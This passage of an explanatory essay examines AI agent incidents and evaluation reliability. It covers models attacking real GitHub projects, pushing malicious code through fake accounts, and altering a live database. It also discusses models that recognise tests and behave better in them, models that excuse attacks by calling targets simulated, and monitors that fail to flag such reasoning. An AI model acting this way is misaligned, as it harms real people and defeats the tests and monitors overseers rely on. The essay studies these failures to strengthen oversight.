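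Newer Anthropic models attacked less in these replays, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. In Anthropic's own replays, which started from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

But Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that wrote this generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test.

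Suppose two new models each attack in 10% of tests. The first attacks at that rate everywhere. The second recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks in half of the rest. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the second model would attack five times as often as the first. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by looking only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

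Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, so a test that the model recognises can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that its target was simulated, and a model that believes this may conclude that nobody will get hurt. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In a separate set of simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models are not always better behaved.

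Developers could also gain false confidence by dismissing a bad result because the model thought it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting isn't real.

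Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 had similarly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged them. The same reasoning could therefore produce both a good test result and no alerts from the monitor, so the two together would be weaker evidence than they seem.

### Pauses, a shelved model and falling confidence

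People do sometimes lose confidence in their safeguards and act on it. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, but OpenAI had begun restarting smaller runs to check its safeguards first. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Kumari reports that Meta, whose Muse Spark model had altered a real website's database during a test, now requires somebody independent to verify that a test environment is isolated.

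These responses followed failures that were already known, so they don't show how companies behave while a safeguard is failing unnoticed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that developers have not become complacent. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in internal alignment tests. OpenAI acted on its own test results, before any outsider had to suffer an attack. The decision also shows that tests can still catch a bad model, even if some models recognise when they are being tested, but it doesn't show how many bad models would pass.

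Company surveys give mixed evidence of false confidence. The share of surveyed firms that felt very prepared fell from 47% to 29%. If safeguards steadily made people complacent, confidence should have risen as companies added them. But IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, in which nine in ten IT leaders thought they could root out rogue agents, while only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. These answers are compatible because finding an agent is easier than working out what it has done. Still, a company that can't quickly tell what an agent has affected may also struggle to tell whether it has fully removed it.

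None of these surveys can show that confidence is false, because they measure how people feel without testing what they can do. Even 29% could be too many. A better study would compare how prepared companies said they felt with how they then performed in a surprise drill.

### The fix and the way people describe it

Much of the false confidence in these cases seems to come from how people described a fix and what they left out. The July repair closed the route it was meant to close, so it would have been true to say that OpenAI had repaired the package service. A fuller description would have said that OpenAI had blocked one flaw, had not looked for others and had no chain-of-thought monitoring on the tests. Anyone who read that would have had much less reason to restart.

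A useful description of a fix would include what it blocks, who has tried to get around it, how capable the agents in the trial were, and how likely the company was to notice a failure. In the quiet-month example, the difference between 53% and 65% is due to the chance of noticing a failure. Companies seldom publish that chance, perhaps because measuring it requires planting failures.

Public accounts can also omit the part of an incident that bears most on confidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the tests resumed, after the sighting in May, the alert in June and the repair, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why its staff were satisfied. OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly. It wrote in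 its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post on the same day that they "should have".

Better descriptions would not prevent every case. Some safeguards make people less attentive by working as designed, as the permission prompts in Claude Code did. An accurate warning about this might help for a while, but people would still have many prompts to read. Anthropic's sandbox made most of the prompts unnecessary, but it also led people to trust the sandbox instead of their own judgement, and they are less likely to see its failures.
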